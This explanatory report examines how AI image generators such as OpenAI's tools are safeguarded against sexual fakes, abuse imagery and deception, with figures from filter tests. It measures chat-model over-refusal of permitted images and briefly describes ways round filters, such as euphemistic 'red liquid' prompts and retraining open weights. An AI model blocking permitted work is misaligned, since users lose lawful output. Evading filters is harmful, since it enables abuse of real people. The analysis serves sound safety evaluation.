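# Judging the safeguards and release procedures of AI image generators

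## How does an image generator reach the public, and where do its safeguards sit?

An AI image generator is a program that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture, or alters an uploaded picture. Developers train its underlying model on very large collections of captioned images, from which the model learns which visual patterns go with which words. DALL·E 3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, uses a method called diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The generator that OpenAI built into its chatbot ChatGPT in March 2025 works more like a language model, predicting each piece of the picture from the pieces before it. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

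Any company that releases an image generator has to decide who may use it, for what, and what happens when someone asks for a picture the company does not want to make. In this report, a safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from an image generator. Developers often call this a "mitigation".

### The harms at issue

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) here means sexualised images of real people, made without their consent. For this harm, a tool's ability to edit photographs matters more than its ability to draw from text. To draw a recognisable person from a prompt alone, a model must have learned that person's face during training, which in practice mostly means someone famous. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the March 2025 generator, notes that the tool could often depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. It could hardly do the same for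 a classmate or a former partner. Once a tool accepts uploads, this limit disappears, because one picture from a social media page supplies the face and the prompt only has to describe the rest.

Some of the editing abilities that ordinary customers want are also useful for making NCII. OpenAI promoted its September 2026 version, Images 2.5, partly on its ability to change a picture's setting or style while keeping more of the original details, and a customer quoted by OpenAI at the launch praised edits that preserve the original's visual identity. A clothing retailer and someone making NCII both need an editor that changes the clothes and leaves the face alone.

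Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can come from either route, since a user can describe an invented child or upload a photograph of a real one. Possessing it is a crime in most of the world (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*).

Other images do harm by deceiving people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) identifies greater realism as the main new risk of that version, because without safeguards it would allow more convincing fakes of real people, places and events, including political ones.

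Violent, hateful and extremist imagery is harder to define, because the same picture can be propaganda or a history lesson depending on the setting. OpenAI's rules of March 2025 generally allowed violence in fictional and artistic work, and hateful symbols in critical or educational work. The company also conceded that a user could bully someone with a picture whose meaning only the target would recognise. A filter that checks only the picture is unlikely to catch this kind of bullying.

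Dangerous instructions are a newer worry. A generator that can render legible text and diagrams can draw a recipe for a weapon as an infographic, which a developer that checks only the text of a chat would miss. For Images 2.0 and its successor, OpenAI wrote a separate version of its biological safety policy for images and applies it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

### One request, step by step

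A ChatGPT user might upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for an image of the colleague on a beach. The request may well be innocent, but no single check can detect all the details that determine whether it is. This is the main reason developers use several checks.

The user's message goes first to the chat model, the language model that replies in ChatGPT. An image is generated only if this model calls the image tool, and its training may lead it to refuse. It may also change the request. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT wrote the prompt the image model received, removing the names of public figures and replacing branded objects with generic ones. By the time of Images 2.5, OpenAI was also running policy checks with a language model at this stage, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

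The next safeguard is the prompt filter, which checks the user's text or uploaded image and can block a request before an image is generated. In 2023, prompt filters were mostly text classifiers (small models that sort messages into allowed and forbidden) and lists of banned words. OpenAI now uses a "safety reasoning model", which it trained on its content policies and which takes in both text and images. The Images 2.5 system also analyses the photograph and the instruction together. This matters for the colleague on the beach, because neither an office portrait nor a request for swimwear breaks a rule by itself, but the combination might.

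Uploaded photographs go through further checks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the March 2025 system, software from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, compared each upload with known abuse images. When the software confirmed a match, OpenAI rejected the upload, banned the account and reported the case to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. A separate classifier looked for abuse images not yet catalogued. Another sorted uploads by whether they showed no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child, and put photographs showing both an adult and a child in the child group. OpenAI refused to edit any photograph in that group. Users could still generate realistic images of children from text, within the other rules.

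If the request passes, the model makes the image. Some developers also intervene at this stage. When a filter flagged a finished DALL·E 3 image as sexually suggestive, the system ran the prompt again and steered sampling away from whatever had triggered the flag.

The output filter then checks the finished image and can block it before the user sees it. This check is needed because a prompt doesn't reliably show what the picture will contain. OpenAI's testers found that people could ask DALL·E 3 for "red liquid" to get images that looked like blood, and that an early version sometimes sexualised women in response to harmless prompts. *GPT Image 2*, documentation from EmpirioLabs, a company that resells access to image models, warns that customers pay for blocked images because the check runs only after the model has made them.

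An image that passes the output filter is then marked to show its origin. OpenAI attaches metadata in an industry format, C2PA, which records where the file came from, and since Images 2.5 it has also embedded SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Both help other people identify the image afterwards, but neither stops anyone from making one.

Finally, the request leaves a record that the developer can review and act on later. A series of requests may look suspicious even if no single request does. OpenAI describes this kind of review most fully for biological misuse. Automated systems and human reviewers check conversations for patterns of abuse, and the company suspends some of the accounts responsible.

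Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's image models, documents a sequence similar to OpenAI's. The model can refuse a request, and filters can block the prompt or the finished image. Each of these sends a different signal to the customer's software. Filter coverage can be uneven. Google Cloud lists codes for sexual content, hate and violence in both prompts and images, but its code for "dangerous content" covers only prompts.

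### Safeguards before and around the request

One of the two safeguards applied before anyone uses the model is the choice of training data. A model trained without explicit images should be worse at making them, so developers run classifiers over the data and remove the images they flag. This filtering can also bias the model. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI replaced its broad filters for sexual and violent images with narrower ones, because the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women and left the model biased against generating images of women.

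The other is safety training, which shapes how a model responds to a forbidden request. The response doesn't have to be an outright refusal. In the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, the system reasons before it draws, and OpenAI trained it to turn such requests into safe pictures.

Some safeguards act on people instead. A usage policy is a developer's written rules on what users may make, with penalties for breaking them. Google's forbids CSAM, NCII and material that helps violent extremism, among other things. OpenAI bars children under 13 from its products and applies tighter limits to users it believes are under 18. In 2025 it also let public figures opt out of being depicted, though this only works if they know about the option.

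Staged access means opening a system to growing groups of users, with a decision at each step. OpenAI gave a small number of testers an early version of DALL·E 3 and used evidence from their use to extend its blocks on public figures. For the video generator Sora 2, OpenAI initially limited invitations and restricted uploads showing realistic people.

### Hosted product, API and open weights

The path above applies when the developer runs the model on its own computers and offers it to the public through its own website or app, which is called a hosted product. A developer can also sell access through an API, a connection that lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive images. Or it can publish open weights, which let anyone download the model's parameters, run them and alter them. What happens to the safeguards differs greatly among these three methods.

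| Safeguard | Hosted product | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, safety training | In place | In place | In place until a user retrains the model |
| Chat model that can refuse | In place | Depends on how the customer connects | Absent unless someone adds one |
| Prompt and output filters | Developer runs them | Developer runs them; customer may loosen some | User can delete them |
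| Marking of images | Developer applies it | Developer applies it | User can leave it out |
| Logs and account penalties | Cover each user | Cover the customer, perhaps not the person typing | None |
| Usage policy | Developer can enforce it | Developer can enforce it against the customer | Licence terms, with little means of enforcement |
| Withdrawal of the model | Possible | Possible | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

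OpenAI's *Image generation*, the company's guide for programmers, describes two ways to generate images through the API. A customer can go through a language model that calls the image tool, much as ChatGPT does, or send prompts straight to the image model, with no chat model in between to refuse them. OpenAI filters prompts and images either way, but the customer can switch the filtering from the standard setting to "low", which is less restrictive. EmpirioLabs passes that option on to its own customers, so a business with no direct dealings with OpenAI may choose the setting.

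Google gives its customers more settings than OpenAI does. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three filter thresholds and warns that the loosest may let through more objectionable content. A separate setting controls whether the model can draw no people, only adults, or people of all ages. The default for Google's Imagen 4 is all ages. However, both companies may vet customers. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify itself before it can use the image models, and according to the documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, generating people may require Google to review and approve the intended use.

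Customers therefore have to do part of the safety work themselves. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* says that developers need to understand and test their models, and that their particular use may raise further considerations. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that scores text and images for harmful content, and a CSAM classifier for organisations it approves. Depending on what the customer adds, a product can have more checks than ChatGPT or only those the host requires.

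A company that hosts an image generator can withdraw it after release. OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API in May 2026 and shut down its first GPT Image model that October.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, users can run it without sending requests to the developer's computers, so the developer cannot filter requests, review records or close accounts. The developer may include a filter in the download, but it is a separate program that the user can remove. Safeguards built into the weights through training, including by leaving out certain kinds of picture, last longest, but a user can undo them by training the model further on the missing kind. The licence may forbid non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), though the developer will seldom learn who has broken it. A company can still host an open model and add all these safeguards back, but they will cover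 only its own service, not other copies of the model.

### System cards

Most of what outsiders know about these layers comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report a system's risks, tests and safeguards at release. System cards grew out of model cards, which are shorter and cover a single model. The wider scope matters for image generators because what reaches the user depends on the filters and the chat model as much as on the image model. The Images 2.5 card, for example, covers the training data, the new risks, each filter, the company's test results, the model's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, and the marking of images.

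The developer writes the system card, picks the tests and decides what to leave out. A card also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI described its March 2025 card as a snapshot of its approach at launch, and said it might later allow edits to photographs of children. By November 2026 the company had reached Images 2.6, which has its own card.

Developers less often publish details about individual filters. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card devoted to its CSAM image classifier, covering the training data, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed it as a rare move in a field where platforms had relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" to find new abuse images. The March 2025 card is an example of the opacity they objected to, since it names Thorn's CSAM classifier as one of the system's protections but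 gives no figure for how often that classifier is right.

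## What does it mean for a safeguard to reduce harm?

A test of a filter cannot by itself show how much harm the filter prevents. If OpenAI had published an accuracy figure for Thorn's classifier, outsiders could judge how well it sorts pictures, but they still could not work out how many children it protects. They would also need to know how many people try to make abuse images with ChatGPT, what those people do when ChatGPT blocks a request, and what they do with a picture once they have it.

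### The chain from intent to injury

Until recently, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making and posting a sexual fake of a real person with AI took four steps. The maker found a capable tool, typically a "nudify" app or website (one built to undress people in photographs) or a specially adapted model. They then obtained and uploaded a photograph of the target, generated the fake in private, and posted it elsewhere. Each step took some effort and gave the maker a chance to give up.

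Adding the wish for the picture at the start and the injury at the end gives a chain that can stand as a simple product:

expected harm = N × t × g × s × d

Here N is the number of people who want a harmful image, t is the fraction of them who try to make one, g is the fraction of those who try and get one from any tool, s is the fraction of those who get one and then share it, and d is the average injury from each shared image. Halving any one of these halves the total harm.

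The formula is a simplification. Some harm occurs before an image is shared. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes offenders who make an explicit picture of a child after the child refuses to send one, then use it for blackmail. The links also affect one another, since more people will try a tool once they hear it works.

A safeguard's effect is the expected harm without it minus the expected harm with it, everything else being equal. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), older safety-critical industries similarly distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any protective measures, from residual risk, which remains after them. Once a developer has released a tool with a filter, outsiders can try to observe the harm that remains. Someone has to estimate the harm that would have occurred without the filter, because that case never happened.

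*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits a misuse scenario into separate parameters and first estimates each one for a world without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review. The added risk is the change in estimated risk when AI is introduced into the scenario. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks and converts companies' thresholds into the additional expected harm per year they imply, though all its inputs are illustrative guesses by its authors.

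The safeguards on an image generator act on different links:

| Link | Safeguards that act on it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Trying (t) | Usage policy, account penalties, staged access | Developers' logs of attempts |
| Getting the image (g) | Training data choices, safety training, chat-model refusals, prompt and output filters | Filter tests, for one tool at a time |
| Sharing (s) | Account penalties; image marking, if platforms check for it | Samples of public posts |
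| Injury (d) | Image marking, if it helps a victim show that a picture is fake; takedown services run by others | Victim surveys |

Filter tests measure only part of what determines whether a safeguard reduces harm. Recall, the share of violating images or requests that a filter catches, measures how one tool handles the prompts its testers chose. A filter with excellent recall may prevent little harm if few people with bad intentions use that tool, or if all of them can use another one instead. A mediocre filter may still prevent a lot of harm if the tool it protects is very convenient.

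A filter's effect also depends on the product's design. Fontana and colleagues studied Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which combines the four old steps into one. The tool is inside the platform, the target's photograph is often already there, and the finished picture appears as a public reply. Because generating the image also shares it, a filter that blocks generation prevents both.

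### Displacement

Some blocked users get the same result from another tool. This is called displacement, and a developer's own figures cannot show it.

Suppose 1,000 people go to a popular image generator for a sexual fake of someone they know, and 800 would succeed without a filter but only 100 succeed with one. Half of the 700 people the filter blocks then succeed elsewhere. The company could truthfully report that the filter cut the tool's output of fakes by 87.5%. But potential victims have more reason to care about the total number of fakes, which has fallen only from 800 to 450. If each fake does the same harm, the filter has reduced total harm by about 44%.

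The second percentage depends on assumptions that the company can't check internally. Harm would fall by the full 87.5% if none of the blocked users went elsewhere, and not at all if all of them did. The displaced pictures may also be worse, because a nudify app can produce full nudity rather than just swimsuits. If each of the 350 displaced pictures did twice as much harm as a picture from the original tool, the filter wouldn't reduce total harm.

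Displacement is probably incomplete. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) considers the reverse case, in which a company weakens its safeguards because a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones. Total misuse would stay the same only if bad actors knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing extra from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Their paper is about general-purpose AI and dangers such as biological weapons, but the first two conditions also apply well to image generators. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may not know which sites will make the image, and may not be willing to pay or install anything. But a filter on ChatGPT makes no difference to someone who already runs an open-weights model at home.

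### Marginal risk

Displacement concerns people whom a safeguard blocks. A related question applies to the whole release: how much harm does it add beyond what people could already do with existing tools? This is its marginal risk. The most developed account is by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who wrote about models with open weights and proposed six steps for assessing any particular misuse. They worked through the steps for digitally altered NCII:

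1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, alter pictures of people they know and of public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** The older software runs on ordinary devices and has spread widely, so the useful defences are mostly on the platforms where people post. StopNCII, a nonprofit service, coordinates takedowns across several of them.
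4. **Show what the new models add.** A user can train an open model to depict one specific person and pass it on, after which people with no skill can use it. Users can also get around its safeguards easily, and there had been several real incidents.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Containing the models is generally not feasible, since many run on a phone or laptop. Acting against specially tailored models and against the spread of the pictures is.
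6. **State the uncertainties.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery, but they judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically. The difference comes from the second and fourth steps of their framework. Attackers already had good tools for finding vulnerabilities, whereas making a convincing fake had previously taken skill.

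They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. Evaluations have not improved much since. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. Developers who say that a release adds little to existing risk have usually not measured how much it adds.

Marginal risk and a safeguard's effect are easy to confuse because both are differences, but they are based on different comparisons. We can separate them in the hypothetical example by also assuming that, if the company had never released its generator, half of the 800 capable users would have succeeded with another tool.

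| Hypothetical case | Fakes from this tool | Fakes from other tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company never releases the tool | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Releases it without the filter | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Releases it with the filter | 100 | 350 | 450 |

The filter prevents 350 fakes, but the filtered release still adds 50 that would not otherwise exist. A company could correctly calculate a large reduction in harm by comparing the filtered release with an unfiltered one, while a critic could correctly calculate an increase by comparing it with no release at all.

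### Does marginal risk let each release excuse the next?

The open models that Kapoor and colleagues treated as the source of added risk in 2024 are now among the existing tools. Anyone releasing a generator today can compare it with those models and find that it adds less risk. The next company can then compare its own generator with that one.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states this objection most bluntly. It gives the example of a laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That risk would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless. Small increases in harm also compound. If ten successive releases each raise total harm by 5%, the total rises by 63%, even though no single release looked alarming.

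Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in them to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of competitors' models. The six include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their frameworks deal with catastrophic dangers, and OpenAI promises in its framework to keep its safeguards stronger than a competitor's. Williams and colleagues still think standards could slip, either because the least careful company sets the baseline for everyone or because many small concessions build up unnoticed.

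One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a further developer may add little risk. In the commenter's invented example, two reckless developers create an 86% chance of catastrophe, and a third raises it to 89%. The increase is small because the catastrophe can happen only once. Non-consensual intimate imagery is different because every fake is a separate injury, and a tool that is easier to use or better known can attract people who would never have visited a nudify site. The argument that the damage is already done is therefore weaker for image generators than for the dangers it was first applied to.

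It is better to keep measuring marginal risk, but against a fixed baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk, so that a series of small increases eventually reaches it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An image company following this advice would estimate how many additional fakes its model would lead to, compared with both a fixed year and today's tools.

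Courts may also reject the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that the same could apply when several models contribute to NCII of one person, but they don't give a full legal analysis.

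Marginal risk is the right tool for deciding whether a particular filter is worth having, but it is too easy a test to be the only one for whether a release is acceptable.

### Measuring harm in the world

Measuring whether a safeguard has reduced harm requires counting something outside the developer's own system. The available counts cover different stages between generating an image and the resulting harm, and each has its own bias. A change in one count around the date of a new safeguard is usually more informative than the total, as long as the counting method has stayed the same.

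**Victim surveys** come closest to measuring the harm itself. For *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. They found that 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse, meaning that someone had taken, made or shared a sexual image of them without consent, or threatened to share one. That figure includes hidden-camera images and leaked private photographs as well as fakes. In an earlier survey by Umbach and others, 1.2% of respondents said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them.

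Such figures vary with the method. Earlier estimates of how many people had an intimate image shared without their consent ranged from 1.1% to 28.5%. Some researchers sampled university students and others sampled the general public, and respondents interpret words such as "nude", "sexual" and "intimate" differently.

UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) gives the largest recent figure for children. It estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, with rates as high as 1 in 25 in some countries. The total is a projection from interviews with about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country. At a rate of 1 in 25, a national sample would include about 40 affected children, and chance alone could shift the estimated rate by more than a percentage point either way. A survey this size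 would therefore not detect a modest improvement from one company's filter.

Surveys also leave out victims who don't know that a fake exists, and those who do know can seldom say which tool made it. A count of victims also doesn't measure how badly they were harmed. Umbach and colleagues found the same overall rate of abuse among men and women, but women reported greater harm.

**Hotline reports** are more frequent than surveys but much easier to misread. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 jump is weak evidence of a rise in AI-generated abuse, because 1.1 million of that year's reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning pictures from the public web before using them to train its models. A researcher writing for Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, wrote that the half-year total had been widely misunderstood.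 Amazon said that none of its 380,000 reports in that half-year concerned AI-generated material.

In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon said that human reviewers had judged 99.6% of its 1,098,047 reports of suspected abuse material in training data to be false positives. Amazon retracted all but 4,376 of the reports.

Of the remaining reports in NCMEC's 2025 total, just over 7,000 concerned users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM, and more than 30,000 concerned people trying to make it by uploading a file with a text prompt. About 133,000 others gave too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI. Reports of attempts can rise because a safeguard is working, since a company that catches more attempts will report more of them.

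Measured growth also depends on the unit counted. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, has at least three growth figures for 2025. The number of reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of images and videos rose by 14%, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The increase in the headline of IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) covers only videos, which had been rare the year before. Growth continued in the first half of 2026, when analysts found 6,310 AI-generated images, against 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images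 Surge 40%* (2026). All these figures depend partly on where analysts look and on whether they can still recognise a fake.

Reports from victims avoid some of these problems. Report Remove, a helpline that IWF runs with the counselling service Childline, lets British under-18s report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, against 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The count relies on the child's belief. The form has also only included an option to report imagery as fake since 2025, so growing familiarity with that option could explain part of the rise.

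**Police reports** cover fewer cases. Among the victims in Umbach and colleagues' survey, 38.8% had made a report to anyone, including the platform, and 30.9% had told nobody. The law also determines what the police record. In February 2026, UNICEF was still calling on governments to include AI-generated content in their definitions of CSAM. A new law or a publicity campaign could therefore raise police figures while the abuse was falling.

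Samples of public posts let researchers examine the pictures and requests directly. Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations with Grok in early 2026 and found sexual fakes in 1,526 of them, about 3% of those that produced an image. They could see only public replies, so anything people made in private is missing. They also couldn't confirm consent, and in 57 of these cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture. They had to drop another 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available, possibly because X or the user had deleted them. If every missing one had been abusive, the true rate would have been almost 6%.

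### What safeguards cost

A filter that blocked every request would score perfectly on all of these measures, so the harm a safeguard prevents has to be weighed against the lawful use it blocks. Even a low rate of over-refusal, or blocking requests that the policy allows, affects many images at the scale of these products. If OpenAI's filters wrongly stopped one image in a hundred, at 4 billion images a week, they would block about 40 million images weekly.

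Safeguards can cause losses more serious than inconvenience. Kapoor and colleagues point out that safety measures on closed models can make some research impossible. They mention a project that had to use a model without safety filters because it simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. They also object that when a developer keeps a model closed, one company sets the limits of acceptable expression for all its users, including people in places and professions that its staff know little about.

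Safeguards also burden some people more than others. The broad training-data filters that OpenAI used before DALL·E 3 disproportionately removed pictures of women, so a similar check on finished images might refuse more harmless pictures of women than of men. OpenAI's 2025 rule against editing any photograph with a realistic child in it mostly affected families. Little published research measures these differences, so their size is uncertain.

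The benefits are uneven too. Umbach and colleagues found higher rates of abuse among younger and LGBTQ+ people. A strict filter on sexual content might protect these groups more than others while also blocking more of their lawful pictures, and an average over all users would hide both effects. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk, but a developer still has to weigh them when choosing how strict to make a filter.

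## What do developers' own filter tests show?

Knowing how often a filter is wrong helps a developer decide how strict to make it. To measure this, the developer runs a large set of prompts through its system and counts the mistakes, which requires deciding which images break the policy. For thousands of images, OpenAI uses a judge model, an AI model that applies the policy in place of a human reviewer. The company has published results of this kind for several versions of ChatGPT's image tool.

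### Four ways to score a filter

Each request in a test falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it leads to a violating image (one that breaks the developer's own policy) and whether the filter blocks it.

| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | A (correct block) | B (miss) |
| Allowed by the policy | C (wrongful block) | D (correct pass) |

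Four measures follow from these counts:

- **Recall** = A / (A + B), the share of violating images or requests that the filter catches.
- **Precision** = A / (A + C), the share of the filter's blocks that were correct.
- **Over-refusal** = C / (C + D), the share of allowed requests that the filter blocks.
- **Unsafe-shown rate** = B / (A + B + C + D), the share of all test prompts that end with a violating image reaching the user.

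Recall and the unsafe-shown rate both depend on the number of misses, but they divide it by different totals. The unsafe-shown rate also depends on how often the model makes a violating image in the first place:

unsafe-shown rate = share of prompts that produce a violating image × (1 − recall)

If 20% of test prompts produce violating images and the filter catches 90% of those images, users see a violating image for 2% of prompts.

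Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that break the policy. Suppose a filter has 95% recall and 1% over-refusal. On a test set of 1,000 violating and 1,000 allowed requests, it blocks 950 of the violating ones and 10 of the others, so its precision is 99%. Violating requests are much rarer in ordinary use. If they make up 100 of 100,000 requests, the same filter correctly blocks 95 and wrongly blocks 999. Fewer than 9% of its blocks are now correct, although its recall hasn't changed. This matters a good deal if the developer also suspends accounts because of blocks, since most of the people blocked have broken no rule.

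OpenAI's March 2025 system included a classifier that decided whether an uploaded photograph showed a realistic child. OpenAI tested it on close to 4,000 images. It recognised 97% of the 1,113 photographs of children, and 80% of the images it labelled as children were correctly labelled. That works out to about 270 false labels among the roughly 2,900 other images, a rate of a little over 9%. But photographs of children made up 28% of the test set. If they made up 2% of real uploads and the rate of false labels stayed the same, fewer than one in five "child" labels would be correct.

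OpenAI had tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, and warned that younger-looking adults might be affected. This seems a reasonable choice when the penalty is a refused edit, but the label would be poor evidence for accusing anyone. The classifier also missed about 33 photographs of children in the test, so the ban on editing children's pictures would not have covered them.

### March 2025: the price of extra refusals

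For the March 2025 release, OpenAI reported both kinds of mistake, using three sets of prompts. The first came from red teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI recruited them from its own network and from the data company Scale AI, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. The second set was made up of synthetic conversations that OpenAI generated to test each part of its policy. The third was text prompts reflecting "real-world scenarios".

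OpenAI ran each set twice, once with only the prompt and output filters and once with the chat model also free to refuse. It published success rates, which convert to these failure rates:

| Test set | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
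| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, chat refusals removed more than a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled over-refusal. Over-refusal rose by about five percentage points for each point taken off the unsafe rate, and by more than eleven on the synthetic prompts. These ratios are rough, because OpenAI doesn't state whether it divided the wrongful refusals by all requests or only by the allowed ones. The two mistakes are also not equally bad, and a developer could reasonably refuse several harmless pictures to prevent one sexual fake, but judging whether that trade-off is acceptable requires both the unsafe rate and the over-refusal rate.

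The trade-off between blocking unsafe images and refusing permitted ones varied by subject. For violent, abusive and hateful imagery, chat refusals cut the red teamers' unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, the unsafe rate fell only from 2.9% to 2.1%, and over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. One likely reason for the larger rise in over-refusal on violence is that OpenAI's rules there depended on context, so a cautious chat model can easily refuse a permitted battle scene along with forbidden images.

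The strangest results in the card are the real-world ones, where unsafe images were more common than on prompts written to defeat the system, and chat refusals hardly helped. OpenAI doesn't explain this. A 7% rate of violations would be surprisingly high across everything ordinary users receive, but the set probably had a larger share of requests on sensitive subjects than normal traffic, since OpenAI drew its examples from across its safety categories. The very low over-refusal rate suggests that the filters seldom blocked anything in this set. Red teamers often ask for something blatant, which a filter can recognise, whereas a mildly worded request may produce an image that breaks the rules without triggering the filter. The judge model may also have flagged borderline images that the filters allowed.

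Whatever the cause, a system may perform worse in ordinary use than in red-team tests. The real-world set also contained only text, so it did not test how the system handled edits of uploaded photographs, the main way of making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

### April 2026: filters that miss some of the same images

For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce violating images across all its safety categories. The judge model found that 685 of the resulting images, or 22%, broke the policy. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 each filter would have caught. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

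| | Prompt filter catches | Prompt filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter catches | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Output filter misses | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The output filter alone had a recall of 87.3% and the prompt filter alone 77.2%. Together they caught 658 images, for a combined recall of 96.1%. The output filter would have stopped most of the images that the prompt filter caught, so the prompt filter added only 60.

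Multiplying the two filters' failure rates underestimates how many violating images got past both. The output filter missed 12.7% of the 685 violating images and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If these failures were independent, about 2.9% of the images, or 20, would have got past both filters. In fact, 27 images got past both, so an image that the output filter missed was somewhat more likely than average to have come from a prompt that the prompt filter missed.

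The two filters can be expected to miss some of the same images because OpenAI builds both to enforce the same policy. A request that the policy doesn't cover, or that disguises its purpose well, may fool both. The evidence from this one test is modest, though, because even if the failures were unrelated, chance would produce a gap of seven or more images in standard mode roughly one time in twenty. In thinking mode, unrelated failures would have let through about 56 images, and 58 got through. OpenAI was right to measure the combined figure directly, since an outsider who had only the separate recall rates would have overestimated the protection in standard mode.

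Thinking mode produced a result that looks contradictory at first:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by either filter | 658 (96.1% of violating) | 406 (87.5% of violating) |
| Would have reached the user | 27 (0.87% of all) | 58 (0.84% of all) |

The filters missed 12.5% of thinking mode's violating images, about three times the share they missed in standard mode. Yet almost exactly the same proportion of prompts in both modes ended with a violating image reaching the user, because OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures, which left far fewer violating images for the filters to catch.

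The violating images that remained were probably also harder to detect. A model trained to avoid blatant violations will still produce some subtle ones, which filters tend to miss. The prompt filter's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, which fits this explanation. OpenAI could therefore raise its filters' recall by removing the image model's safety training. The model would then produce many more obvious violations and the filters would catch most of them, but users would be no safer.

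The thinking-mode sample is less informative than its size suggests because it includes repeated prompts. The first run of 3,112 prompts produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. Repeating them improves the estimate for those prompts but adds no information about prompts outside the set.

### Who checks the judge?

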